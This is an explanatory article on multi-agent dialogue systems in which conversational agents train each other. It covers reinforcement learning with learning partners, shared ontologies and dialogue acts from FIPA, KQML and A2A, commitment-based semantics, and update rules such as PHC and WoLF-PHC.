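# Multi-agent dialogue systems: conversational agents that communicate and train each other online

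## What it means for conversational agents to train each other

In a multi-agent dialogue system, two or more conversational agents (programs that converse in speech or text) each learn from what the others say and do. The agents may cooperate, as when one looks for a restaurant and the other has the listings, or compete, as when they haggle over a set of goods. Researchers have built such systems since at least 2005, at first because they lacked people for their programs to practise on. As of 2026, most of the agents are large language models. "Training each other" covers several arrangements.

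### A conversation about restaurants

Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, built two agents that talk about places to eat in Cambridge. The seeker starts each conversation with a goal, and the provider has a database. In one of the better conversations, the seeker's goal is to find a cheap Italian restaurant and get its address and phone number. The provider opens with a greeting, and the seeker replies "cheap restaurant". The provider asks which part of town, and the seeker, whose goal includes no area, answers "italian food". The provider offers a Pizza Hut in the city centre and gives its phone number and address on request. The seeker then produces no output, the provider asks about the part of town again, and the two say goodbye.

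Each agent has four parts. Language understanding turns a sentence into a structured record. For example, "Book me an Italian restaurant in the south part of the city" becomes an intent to book a restaurant, with food = Italian and area = south. Food and area are slots, properties that take a value. State tracking accumulates these records from turn to turn. The provider's state holds the seeker's constraints and requests, the restaurant under discussion, and figures such as the number of matches in the database. The seeker's state holds its goal and whatever the provider has told it. The dialogue policy uses the state to pick the next dialogue act, which consists of an action (inform, request, offer) and its arguments. Language generation turns that act into words, in this system by producing a sentence with blanks and then filling them in.

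A conversation can go wrong in several of these places. In one failed exchange, the provider asked about the part of town and the seeker understood the question correctly, but its half-trained policy chose to name a type of food. Later the provider's policy correctly chose to give a phone number, but its generator produced a postcode. When the provider did give a correct phone number, the seeker's understanding component kept only the area code. Neither agent could inspect the other's components to find the fault, since each observed only its partner's words and a reward.

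Papangelis and colleagues trained the understanding and generation parts beforehand on recorded conversations. Only the two policies learned online, while the agents talked.

### Learning from a score

Designers usually train a policy with reinforcement learning, which *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes as learning through trial and error. At each turn, the agent is in some state, takes an action (here a dialogue act) and receives a numerical reward. An episode is one whole conversation. Designers typically give a small penalty for every action and a large reward for finishing the task, and leave the agent to work out how to finish it.

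Recorded conversations cannot replace this process, even when they are labeled as successes or failures. Labeling a booking as successful does not show which question was best to ask at turn three. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that an agent that imitates recordings can learn the strategy the old system used most often, which may not be the best.

Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action. The entry estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry:

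$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far new experience overrides the old estimate, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose the seeker has an offer but no phone number, and asks for the number. If that leads to a state from which conversations usually succeed, the entry for asking goes up. The agent also has to take a random action now and then, or it would keep repeating the first action that worked and never discover a better one.

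The theory behind the table assumes that the probability of each outcome, given a state and an action, stays the same from the first episode to the last. For a dialogue agent, the partner produces those outcomes.

### Why designers turned to a second learner

Learning by trial and error takes many more conversations than people usually supply. Schatzmann and colleagues cite a project with around 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states at a time when an annotated collection typically held around 10<sup>3</sup> dialogues. Training on live users produces good policies, but it takes thousands of conversations even in a small domain, and some of them go badly for the user. *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants* (English and Heeman, 2005) describes how the designer of an earlier email assistant let it try only policies that could complete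 the task, so that no volunteer would have to use a system that couldn't.

The standard way round this is a simulated user, a program that plays the human. Designers fit it to whatever recordings they have, then let the dialogue system practise against it for as long as they like. But Liu and Lane (2017), in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, call building a good simulated user "often as difficult as building a good dialog agent". Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, explain why this is so in negotiation, where the simulated user needs the same skills as the system because both are negotiators. They also note that nobody had settled whether a good simulated user should copy real people faithfully or behave more randomly to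 expose the system to more situations. English and Heeman also worried that a partner modelled on people steers the learner towards the policies that designers would have written by hand anyway.

If the simulated user is as much work as the system, why not let it learn too?

Language models have made users easy to simulate, but the simulations are often poor. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained as helpful assistants play users badly, and that better assistants play them worse. When a model trained specifically to behave like a user took over that role, the score of GPT-4o, a strong assistant of the time, fell from 74.6% to 57.4% on simulated coding and mathematics conversations. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one assistant against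 different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training against a model told to role-play a user had no measurable benefit, as people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. Training against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages raised that to 58%. Fine-tuned simulators sound natural, but *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes them as extremely poor at keeping to the task.

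These results support the old complaint about simulated users, but they are a weak argument for using a second learner. The improvement in the experiment by Suh and colleagues came from human data, which two agents that learn only from each other don't have.

### The furniture experiment

According to Georgila and colleagues, English and Heeman were the first in dialogue research to train both agents in a conversation at once. Their two agents had to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Each item was worth points, and each agent had private preferences, such as wanting a lamp if the room contained a red couch. Violating a preference reduced the score regardless of which agent held it, so the task was fully cooperative.

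An agent could propose an item, accept or reject a proposal, inform its partner of preferences that the proposal violated, or release the turn. Its state consisted of five yes-or-no facts, such as whether a proposal was pending and whether the agent knew of a better item. That makes 32 states and a tiny table of 160 state-action pairs. The policy did not distinguish between items such as a blue chair and a red desk. A fixed routine picked the item, and the agents learned only how to conduct the discussion. At the end of each dialogue, both agents received the same score, which was the quality of the furnishing minus a penalty for length.

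Learning together caused a problem early on, because each agent was learning the best response to a partner that had not yet learned a useful policy, and the habits they formed then tended to persist. English and Heeman therefore began with mostly random actions and reduced the randomness over 200 rounds of 200 dialogues, so that neither agent relied on the other's policy before that policy had developed.

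Training the agents together worked most of the time. At one of the best settings for the length penalty, 63% of the learned policies reached the top score of about 44.8. The lowest scores were still near 43.8, and most of the gap came from the length of the dialogues. By comparison, a pair in which one agent proposed everything and the other agreed scored 32.5. When English and Heeman trained ten pairs and kept the best, the selected pairs averaged 44.90, compared with 45.04 for the best pair of hand-written policies.

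English and Heeman also tested the learned system policies with hand-written partners, and the scores held up well, though the dialogues were somewhat longer. This is a better test than pairing each agent with the partner it trained with. The agents still exchanged only dialogue acts, not language, and no people took part. English and Heeman say that a real user may not behave like the learned one.

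### Four things called "training each other"

The furniture agents are a case of concurrent learning, in which two or more agents change their policies during the same run of conversations. Comparing each agent with a copy saved before the run should show that both changed, each through updates to its own policy. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies concurrent learning to language models, training one as a car salesperson and a separate one as the customer. The models have separate rewards, and updates to one don't change the other.

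Many systems that look similar train the learner with a fixed partner, whose policy doesn't change. A partner is fixed if, apart from chance, it would respond to the same conversation in the same way on the last day of training as on the first. The assistants that Suh and colleagues trained had fixed partners. So do the agents in *MIMESIS* (2026), although the simulated user there was itself trained with reinforcement learning, because that training ends before the agents' training begins. Wang and colleagues argue that a learner trained with a single fixed partner tends to exploit that partner's quirks and does worse with others.

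In self-play, copies of one model take the different roles. An update made for one role therefore also changes the model that plays the others, which distinguishes self-play from training separate models. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model to speak for every participant in a group conversation and updates it from all of their experiences. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains models on two-player games in which both players have the same parameters, $\theta_0=\theta_1=\theta$.

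In-context adaptation changes an agent's behaviour through the messages in its context or the notes in its memory, without changing the model's weights. To test for it, one can clear the context and memory and see whether the old behaviour returns. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of telling a language model that Google has a new chief executive. The model uses the new name for the rest of the session but gives the next user who asks the old one. Stored memory can extend the adaptation over many sessions.

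Liu and Lane's restaurant agents fall between two of these. To avoid having both policies change at once, Liu and Lane froze one agent for 100 dialogues while the other learned, then swapped them, and repeated this until the policies settled. The learner has a fixed partner within each block of 100 dialogues, but over the whole run both policies change in response to each other, so it makes more sense to count this as concurrent learning in slow alternation. Trained this way, the dialogue agent completed 64.7% of tasks, against 50.6% when only that agent learned and 35.3% with no reinforcement learning. These were simulated conversations, however, and some of the gain probably comes from a simulated user that had learned to be easier to help.

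*EAU* (2026) is harder to classify because its simulated user changes but does not itself learn from the conversations. The agent learns by reinforcement, while a supervising program reads the training records and edits the simulated user. The paper calls this "co-evolution" and acknowledges the asymmetry.

### From separate parts to one network

The idea did not catch on immediately after 2005, and Heeman's 2009 follow-up went back to a hand-crafted simulated user. Work on "co-adaptation" between 2012 and 2014 inferred the rewards of both user and system from recorded dialogues, then let the two policies adjust to each other. Georgila and colleagues (2014) used algorithms designed for a partner that keeps changing and tested them on agents dividing up fruit. Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, objected that earlier methods still treated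 the other side's behavior as temporarily fixed, and proposed solving for both strategies jointly. All of these agents exchanged dialogue acts. Liu and Lane's (2017) agents read written sentences, though templates still produced the replies. Papangelis and colleagues (2019) had both agents learn while communicating only in language they generated themselves.

Language models then replaced the separate parts with a single network. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, each agent's network takes the conversation so far, plus any private information, and produces the next utterance, handling understanding, tracking, policy and generation internally. This spares designers a lot of work. It also lets a reward for closing a deal change the agent's wording as well as its strategy, whereas the restaurant agents could change only their choice of act. Some of the old structure remains, though.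 Wang and colleagues train their simulated car buyer to write a short record before each reply, containing a dialogue action, the stage of the call and scores for willingness and patience.

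## Shared ontologies and dialogue acts: what agents must agree on before they talk

The restaurant agents could exchange "food = Italian" because their designers had given both a slot named food, with Italian among its values. An ontology is a list of the things, properties and permitted values that agents can talk about in a task. One for restaurants might have slots for food, area, price range, phone number and address, and permit five areas and three price ranges. A seeker cannot ask for a river view if the ontology has no slot for views.

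Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, use "ontology" in a fuller sense that comes from work on knowledge bases. Their ontologies contain terms, their definitions and axioms relating them, so a program could infer, for instance, that every trattoria is an Italian restaurant. Most dialogue systems use only a list of terms.

The ontology determines which arguments a dialogue act can have, and the act determines how the utterance uses them. In the lecture slides *Agent Communication*, the content "the door is closed" appears with three different acts. As a request it means "please close the door", as an inform it is a statement that the door is closed, and as an inquiry it is a question about whether it is. Two agents that share an ontology can therefore still misunderstand each other if one takes an inquiry for a request.

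This division comes from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action. Designers define the acts as finely as the task requires. The restaurant agents chose among 23 actions, while bargaining agents often have only a few broad ones, such as propose and accept.

### One request in three notations

Suppose the seeker wants an Italian restaurant in the south of the city. In a slot-filling system, it sends this act:

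```
inform(food = Italian, area = south)
```

The message has no field for the sender's name or the ontology's name because two agents built by one team don't need either. The act is called an "inform", even though the seeker wants something, because the user in these systems by convention informs the provider of its constraints. It uses "request" only for slots whose values it wants to learn, as in request(phone).

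Agents from different builders can't rely on a convention like that, and in the 1990s researchers tried to write standard languages for them. The first to spread widely was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. A KQML message wraps its content in labels for the act, the sender, the receiver, the notation and the ontology. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, then produced its own language, with almost the same syntax but different definitions of the acts. The seeker's request could look like this in FIPA's language:

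```
(query-ref
  :sender (agent-identifier :name seeker)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name provider))
  :content
    "((any ?x (and (restaurant ?x)
                   (= (food ?x) italian)
                   (= (area ?x) south))))"
  :language FIPA-SL
  :ontology cambridge-restaurants
  :reply-with query1)
```

The first word, query-ref, is the act. An agent uses it to ask for an object that fits a description, here any *x* that is a restaurant, serves Italian food and is in the south. The slot-filling version labels this act inform, so a program that translated acts by name would get it wrong. The language field identifies the logical notation of the content, and the ontology field identifies the vocabulary that defines "restaurant" and "italian". The *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists thirteen fields, of which only the act is mandatory. A provider that doesn't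 recognise the ontology can reply with a not-understood act and give that as the reason.

As of 2026, agents built on language models more often use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the project, version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026. A message in that version, on the pattern of an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, would be:

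```
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Find me an Italian restaurant in the south of the city"}
    ]
  }
}
```

This message has no field for the act or the ontology, so the provider's language model has to infer both from the sentence. A part can also carry structured data, so the seeker could send food and area as named values, but A2A does not specify the names. Besides messages, A2A standardises a description of each agent and its abilities (the Agent Card), a record of each piece of work (the Task) and the work's product (the Artifact). Agents using different versions of A2A may not agree even on form. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that version 1.0 breaks compatibility with older clients.

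The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in 2024 and hosted by the same organization as A2A, connects a model to tools and data. Under MCP, the provider would be a tool, and the seeker would call it with named arguments, for example a search function with food set to "Italian" and area set to "south". Such a call closely resembles the slot-filling act. The tool's schema lists the arguments it takes, so it works as a small ontology that the tool's owner writes and the model reads when it needs the tool.

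### Defining "inform" by what the sender believes

FIPA wanted an act to mean the same thing whoever built the agent, so it defined acts in formal logic. FIPA (2000), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, gives this definition of the act by which agent $i$ informs agent $j$ of a proposition $\varphi$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\langle i,\ \mathrm{inform}(j,\varphi)\rangle\\
&\quad\text{FP: } B_i\varphi \,\wedge\, \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)\\
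&\quad\text{RE: } B_j\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

FP stands for feasibility precondition, which must hold before the sender may perform the act. $B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ either believes $\varphi$ or believes it is false, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ leans one way without being sure. So the sender must believe what it says and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it, but it does not have to check what the receiver knows.

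RE stands for rational effect, the result the sender aims for, which here is that the receiver comes to believe $\varphi$. The message doesn't guarantee this effect. $j$ may conclude that $i$ believes $\varphi$ and wants $j$ to believe it too, but whether $j$ believes $\varphi$ itself depends on how far it trusts $i$. Labrou and colleagues add that the effect has no bearing on whether the sender complies with the standard, so an agent can comply fully even if no other agent believes it.

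Many other acts depend on this definition, because FIPA built most of its 22 acts from a few primitives. For example, an agent agrees to a request by informing the other agent that it intends to do what was asked.

The preconditions sometimes fit ordinary conversation badly. A provider checking what it heard might repeat, "So, Italian food in the south". It can't be informing the seeker, since it believes that the seeker knows its own wishes. FIPA's separate confirm act doesn't fit either, because it is reserved for receivers that are uncertain about what they are being told. KQML had a similar problem. Under the semantics that Labrou and colleagues describe, an agent may tell its partner something only if it knows that the partner wants to know, which rules out unsolicited information. They suggest adding an act called "proactive-tell" to allow it.

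### Defining it by what the sender owes

These definitions assume that an agent has beliefs and that somebody can find out what they are. The restaurant provider's policy chose a phone number, but its generator produced a postcode. If the provider's beliefs are whatever its database contains, it didn't believe that the postcode was the phone number, so it broke FIPA's precondition for informing. The seeker couldn't tell, because it couldn't see the database.

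In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh's main practical objection to definitions like FIPA's is that an outsider cannot verify an agent's beliefs without access to its internal construction. Even access may not make verification possible, because the available theories of belief don't determine a unique set of beliefs for a given program. Labrou and colleagues raise a similar problem for programmers. If an agent's code doesn't represent beliefs or intentions, its programmer will most likely rely on an intuitive sense of what "inform" means, and the formal definition will have no effect.

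In *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, Fornara and Colombetti (2002) grant that beliefs are a reasonable basis for defining dialogue acts when one team builds all the agents and can make them sincere. But they point out that this doesn't hold for competing agents from different vendors.

Singh instead defines acts by the public commitments they create. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the person had in mind. Similarly, an agent $x$ that informs $y$ of $p$ takes on the commitment $C(x,y,p)$, so $y$ can hold $x$ to the truth of $p$ without knowing what $x$ believes. The agent also takes on $C(x,y,xBp)$, a commitment to being sincere, and a commitment to the wider group that it has grounds for what it says. Sincerity is still hard to check, and Singh admits that insincerity may come to light only when an agent contradicts itself.

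Fornara and Colombetti represented commitments as records that a program can create and update. Each record has a debtor, a creditor, content and a state. When the provider informs the seeker of a phone number, the system creates an active commitment with the provider as debtor. The state changes to fulfilled if the content proves true and to violated if it proves false. If the provider gave a postcode as the phone number, the seeker could discover the violation by dialling it.

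Fornara and Colombetti treat requests differently because one agent can't commit another to anything. In their scheme, a request creates a "precommitment", which becomes a commitment if the hearer accepts it. Refusing cancels the precommitment, and it lapses if the hearer doesn't respond in time. They acknowledge that their scheme loses the distinction people make between informing someone that you will do something and promising to do it, since both create the same commitment.

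Commitments can also replace fixed scripts for whole conversations. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, use the example of NetBill, a protocol for buying goods online. The customer asks for a quote, the merchant gives one, the customer accepts, the merchant sends the goods in encrypted form, and the customer pays and receives the decryption key. A script that fixes this order would stop a merchant from sending the goods first as a free trial, even if both sides wanted this.

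Yolum and Singh instead specify what each message does to the commitments between the two. One of these is

$$CC(\text{merchant},\ \text{customer},\ \text{paidMoney},\ \text{deliveredGoods})$$

which means that the merchant will owe the customer the goods once the customer has paid. Payment turns it into an unconditional commitment, and delivery discharges that. The agents may take whatever route the preconditions of the messages allow, and a run is complete when no unconditional commitment is still open. If one is open at the end, anyone with the record of the conversation can see which agent has failed to do what.

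This answers most of the objection about private beliefs, but something still has to establish the facts. Fornara and Colombetti leave that to a "notifier", a component that marks the content of a commitment as true or false. A notifier can easily check a phone number or a delivery. But if a seller lies about the lowest price it can accept, it violates a commitment and no notifier can detect the violation, because the limit is private to the seller. So when agents bargain, commitments are not much easier to check than beliefs on the points where an agent gains by lying.

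### Does a shared ontology guarantee a shared meaning?

Neither kind of definition covers the content of the message. If the provider commits itself to the claim that a restaurant is in the south, both agents need to mean the same area by "south".

Suppose both agents name cambridge-restaurants in the ontology field. The provider offers a restaurant that it lists under south, but the seeker's map shows it in the centre. Both agents have used permitted values of the right slot. A list of values doesn't specify where the south begins or which prices count as cheap. A fuller ontology could define the boundary on a map or set a price limit. But definitions use further terms, so designers eventually have to stop defining and trust that everyone interprets those terms the same way.

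Agents can also share every definition but differ on the facts. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent asks another for the current prime minister of the United Kingdom, using an ontology called world-politics, and receives the answer "Tony Blair". Two agents with the same ontology but data from different years would give different names. In its message specification, FIPA leaves the interpretation of content to the receiver and notes that sender and receiver may interpret a referring expression differently.

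In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) are harsher, calling FIPA's ontology field "merely a label" and arguing that FIPA had no mechanism for aligning two ontologies when agents did not already share one. FIPA's own advice supports them, since it lets agents omit the field when their community commonly understands the vocabulary, which is also when the field is most dependable.

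The criticism is a fair one of the message format, but less fair of the period as a whole. Labrou and colleagues describe tools from Stanford, built around a language called Ontolingua, that let scattered groups agree on an ontology, check it for consistency and publish it on a server. They also describe InfoSleuth, a KQML system with a dedicated agent that helped combine information from different sources. All of this depended on people writing and maintaining ontologies by hand. In *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 agent protocols, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) judge the results too rigid for open-ended settings.

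Agents that share exactly the same ontology can still make mistakes when mapping words to it. Both restaurant agents had a slot for phone numbers, but the seeker's understanding component kept only the area code.

A shared ontology does not guarantee that agents will understand each other, but it prevents one kind of failure, in which an agent uses a term that its partner does not recognize. It also makes some other failures easier to find, because a program can compare the two agents' records slot by slot.

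### Language models and the missing ontology

Language models largely remove the problem of unknown terms. Their training text contains "Italian", "south" and "view of the river" in a huge number of sentences, so nobody has to list these terms for them. A model can usually produce a sensible interpretation of what the seeker wants where an agent of 2002 would have replied not-understood.

It is harder to tell whether the receiving agent has understood the message correctly, and current protocols offer little help. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the 18 protocols they examined handle delivery, streaming and message formats increasingly well, but give agents limited means to clarify a request, align their context or verify what was meant. For example, MCP and A2A can ensure that "Book a flight to Springfield" arrives in a valid form, but neither specifies how the agents should settle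 which Springfield the customer means. Developers handle these problems in prompts and in custom code around the model. That may work for one pair of agents, but another developer's agent won't have the same prompt.

A2A also doesn't define acts by mental states. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents don't have to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. An A2A Task resembles Fornara and Colombetti's commitment record in some ways, since it gives a piece of work an identity, a state and a history that both sides can refer to. But the agent doing the work reports the state itself, and no separate notifier checks whether the restaurant it found is really in the south.

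Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, propose bringing back a shared ontology. Before starting a task, two agents would agree on a named, versioned schema that both support, then check each request against it. If the schema for booking a flight requires an airport code and the customer has only said "New York", the receiving agent would send a query instead of picking an airport.

They tested the checking step on two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Gemma, and compared three ways of handling a request. The model could guess, optionally ask a question first, or go through the fields of a schema and ask about any that were ambiguous or missing. The requests were general-knowledge questions with more than one reading and flight bookings that left the choice of airline open. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous requests that each model got right.

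| Method | Questions, Sonnet | Questions, Gemma | Flights, Sonnet | Flights, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 35 | 25 | 0 | 16 |
| Ask if it sees fit | 44 | 28 | 67 | 75 |
| Check against a schema | 52 | 38 | 72 | 88 |

Fleming and colleagues emphasise the schema's improvement over guessing, which is as much as 72 points. It is fairer to compare the schema with a model that is allowed to ask questions, and the improvement is then 5 to 13 points.

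When Sonnet was free to ask for clarification, it averaged 1.10 model calls per ambiguous question, so it asked in at most about one case in ten and answered the rest directly. On the ambiguous flight bookings, it averaged 2.93 calls. Sonnet readily noticed that a customer had not named an airline, but it rarely noticed, or at least rarely acted on, a second reading of a question.

A further test on Sonnet supports the same conclusion. Fleming and colleagues kept the procedure but removed the list of possible values from the schema. On a sample of the questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, about the same as guessing. On the flights it stayed at 72%. A language model can apparently do without an ontology when a request is missing information, because it can notice what is missing. When a word or phrase has two meanings, the model tends to choose one and give its partner a fluent answer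 that doesn't show there was a choice.

The experiment was small in places, with only 57 ambiguous flight bookings and one run per condition. The program that answered the models' queries was always right, unlike a real partner. The larger problem is that the schema for a general-knowledge question must contain that question's possible readings, and outside a specially annotated dataset, someone would have to think of them in advance. This is feasible for the areas and price ranges in a restaurant guide, but not for everything two language models might discuss.

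## Learning while the partner is also learning

Two agents that understand each other's dialogue acts still have to learn when to use them. The estimates in a Q-learning table are only useful if the acts keep working about as well as before, which they do with a fixed partner. But a partner that is also learning may start to refuse an offer it used to accept, because it has found that it can get more by waiting.

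### One learner or several

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A stochastic game extends this model to several agents. The table follows the definitions from Georgila and colleagues' 2014 study of agents dividing up fruit.

| | Markov decision process | Stochastic game |
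|---|---|---|
| Agents | one | $n$ |
| States | $S$ | $S$ |
| Actions | $A$ | $A_1,\dots,A_n$, one set per agent |
| Probability of reaching state $s'$ | $T(s,a,s')$ | $T(s,a_1,\dots,a_n,s')$ |
| Reward | $R(s,a)$ | $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ for each agent $i$ |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| Policy | $\pi(s)$, an action for each state | $\pi_i(s,a_i)$, a probability for each action |

The important changes are that the next state depends on everyone's actions and that each agent has its own reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, traces all the difficulties of multi-agent learning to these two changes. Policies become probabilistic because in some games an agent that always does the same thing is easy to beat. In the definition, all agents act at once, but it also covers conversation, where only one agent acts in each state.

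If the partner's policy $\pi_2$ is fixed, the game turns back into an MDP for the learner. As Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, shows, the partner's choices can simply become part of the transition probabilities:

$$\hat T(s,a_1,s') = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(s,a_2)\,T(s,a_1,a_2,s')$$

Suppose Agent 1 offers its partner all the oranges and keeps the apples, and the partner accepts this nine times out of ten. The offer then leads to a deal with probability 0.9, and Q-learning can estimate its value in the usual way. If the partner later learns to hold out and accepts only three times out of ten, the same offer in the same state leads to a deal with probability 0.3. $\hat T$ is therefore non-stationary, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

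The game as a whole is still Markovian, because $T$ hasn't changed, but Agent 1 sees only part of it. The partner's reply depends on what it learned in earlier conversations, and the current state contains no record of those. An MDP can still model a partner with a memory if the state includes the contents of the memory. For a learning partner, though, the state would have to include its whole table of estimates, which Agent 1 can't see.

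Agent 1's table now mixes experience from different periods. Its entry for the offer averages over periods when the partner accepted anywhere from three to nine times in ten. Garrido-Merchán points out that such an average is not the value of any fixed game. Q-learning may still reach a good policy, but the proof that it will do so no longer applies.

An early partner can also do lasting damage. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each choose one of three actions, here called A, B and C, and both receive the payoff shown.

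| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The agents would score highest if both played A. But at the start of training, each agent's partner chooses at random, so A averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or −3.3, while B averages −4.7 and C averages 1.3. Each agent therefore learns to play C. Once both play C, neither can gain by changing alone, because A against C scores 0. They keep scoring 4 instead of 10. Longer training with the same random partner would not help, since the estimates are correct for that partner. English and Heeman's furniture agents had a similar problem with habits formed in response to a partner that had not yet learned anything useful.

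### Three update rules

Georgila and colleagues compared Q-learning with policy hill-climbing (PHC) and a variant called WoLF-PHC, for "win or learn fast". PHC and WoLF-PHC come from *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002). All three algorithms update their table of estimates with the Q-learning rule and its learning rate $\alpha$, but they differ in how they use the estimates to choose actions. When it isn't exploring, a Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest entry, so a very small change in the table can reverse its choice. For example, if accepting an offer has an entry of 1,001 and holding out has 1,000, the agent always accepts. If the entry for accepting then falls by two points, the agent switches to holding out, and a partner that had adjusted to it has to start again.

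PHC keeps a separate probability for every action and moves those probabilities a little at a time towards the action with the highest entry:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi(s,a) &\leftarrow \pi(s,a) + \Delta_{sa}\\[4pt]
\Delta_{sa} &= \begin{cases} -\delta_{sa} & \text{if } a \neq \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\\ \sum_{a'\neq a}\delta_{sa'} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\\[4pt]
\delta_{sa} &= \min\!\left(\pi(s,a),\ \frac{\delta}{|A_i|-1}\right)
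\end{aligned}
$$

The update moves an equal amount of probability from every other action to the best one. The minimum in the last line stops a probability from falling below zero. The step size $\delta$ controls how fast the policy changes, while $\alpha$ controls how fast the estimates change.

With one apple and one orange to divide, an agent in the fruit experiment has five possible actions: four offers and accept. If each starts with a probability of 0.2, an update with $\delta = 0.2$ lowers each of the four inferior actions by 0.2/4 = 0.05, to 0.15, and raises the best one to 0.4. With $\delta = 0.05$, each inferior action falls by only 0.0125 and the best one rises to 0.25. If the same action stays best, its probability reaches 1 after four updates with the larger step and sixteen with the smaller. With an unlimited step, it would reach 1 after a single update, and PHC would be the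 same as Q-learning.

WoLF-PHC switches between two step sizes, a small one for when the agent is "winning" and a large one for when it is "losing". To decide which applies, it keeps a running average $\tilde\pi$ of all the policies it has followed in a state. After the visit number $C(s)$ to that state, it updates the average and picks the step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde\pi(s,a) &\leftarrow \tilde\pi(s,a) + \frac{1}{C(s)}\bigl(\pi(s,a)-\tilde\pi(s,a)\bigr)\\[4pt]
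\delta &= \begin{cases}\delta_W & \text{if } V(\pi) > V(\tilde\pi)\\ \delta_{LF} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $V(p)=\sum_a p(s,a)\,Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of what it will earn on average from state $s$ if it picks actions with the probabilities in policy $p$. The agent is winning when its present policy would earn more than its average past policy would earn now, whether or not it is beating the partner. Suppose holding out has a Q-value of 100 and conceding has a Q-value of 60. The agent now holds out 70% of the time, compared with 50% on average over its history. Its present policy is worth 88 and its average policy 80, so it is winning and takes small steps. If the partner changes and the two Q-values swap, the present policy is worth 72 and the average policy still 80, so the agent takes large steps until it has caught up.

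### Why learn slowly when winning?

Learning quickly all the time can hurt an agent, because success against a partner that is still learning often comes from a mistake the partner is about to correct. In Bowling's words, the partner's policy is likely to change when things seem "too good to be true", and an agent that has rushed to exploit the mistake will then have to change its own policy a lot to recover.

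Matching pennies shows the mechanism. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. The only one in this game is for both players to show heads half the time.

Suppose both players favour heads. The matcher is winning and would gain by showing heads even more often, while its opponent is losing and shifts towards tails. If they learn at the same speed, the matcher has moved well away from an even split by the time the opponent starts to favour tails. The matcher then starts losing and has to reverse, and the two keep cycling. If the winner learns slowly and the loser quickly, the matcher doesn't move far before the opponent starts to favour tails, and it returns quickly once it starts to lose, so each swing is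 smaller than the last.

In Bowling's experiments with matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, PHC circled the equilibrium with no sign of settling, while WoLF-PHC spiralled in towards it. He also trained agents on a small game of grid soccer, then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. WoLF-PHC did better against its challenger than PHC did with either the large or the small step. So the improvement came from changing the learning speed at the right moments, not from a better constant speed.

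Circling can be hard to notice. When two copies of one policy play rock-paper-scissors, their average score is zero whatever the policy is, so a graph of the score stays flat while the behaviour keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring how much a newly trained best response could win against each policy, which is roughly what Bowling's challengers did.

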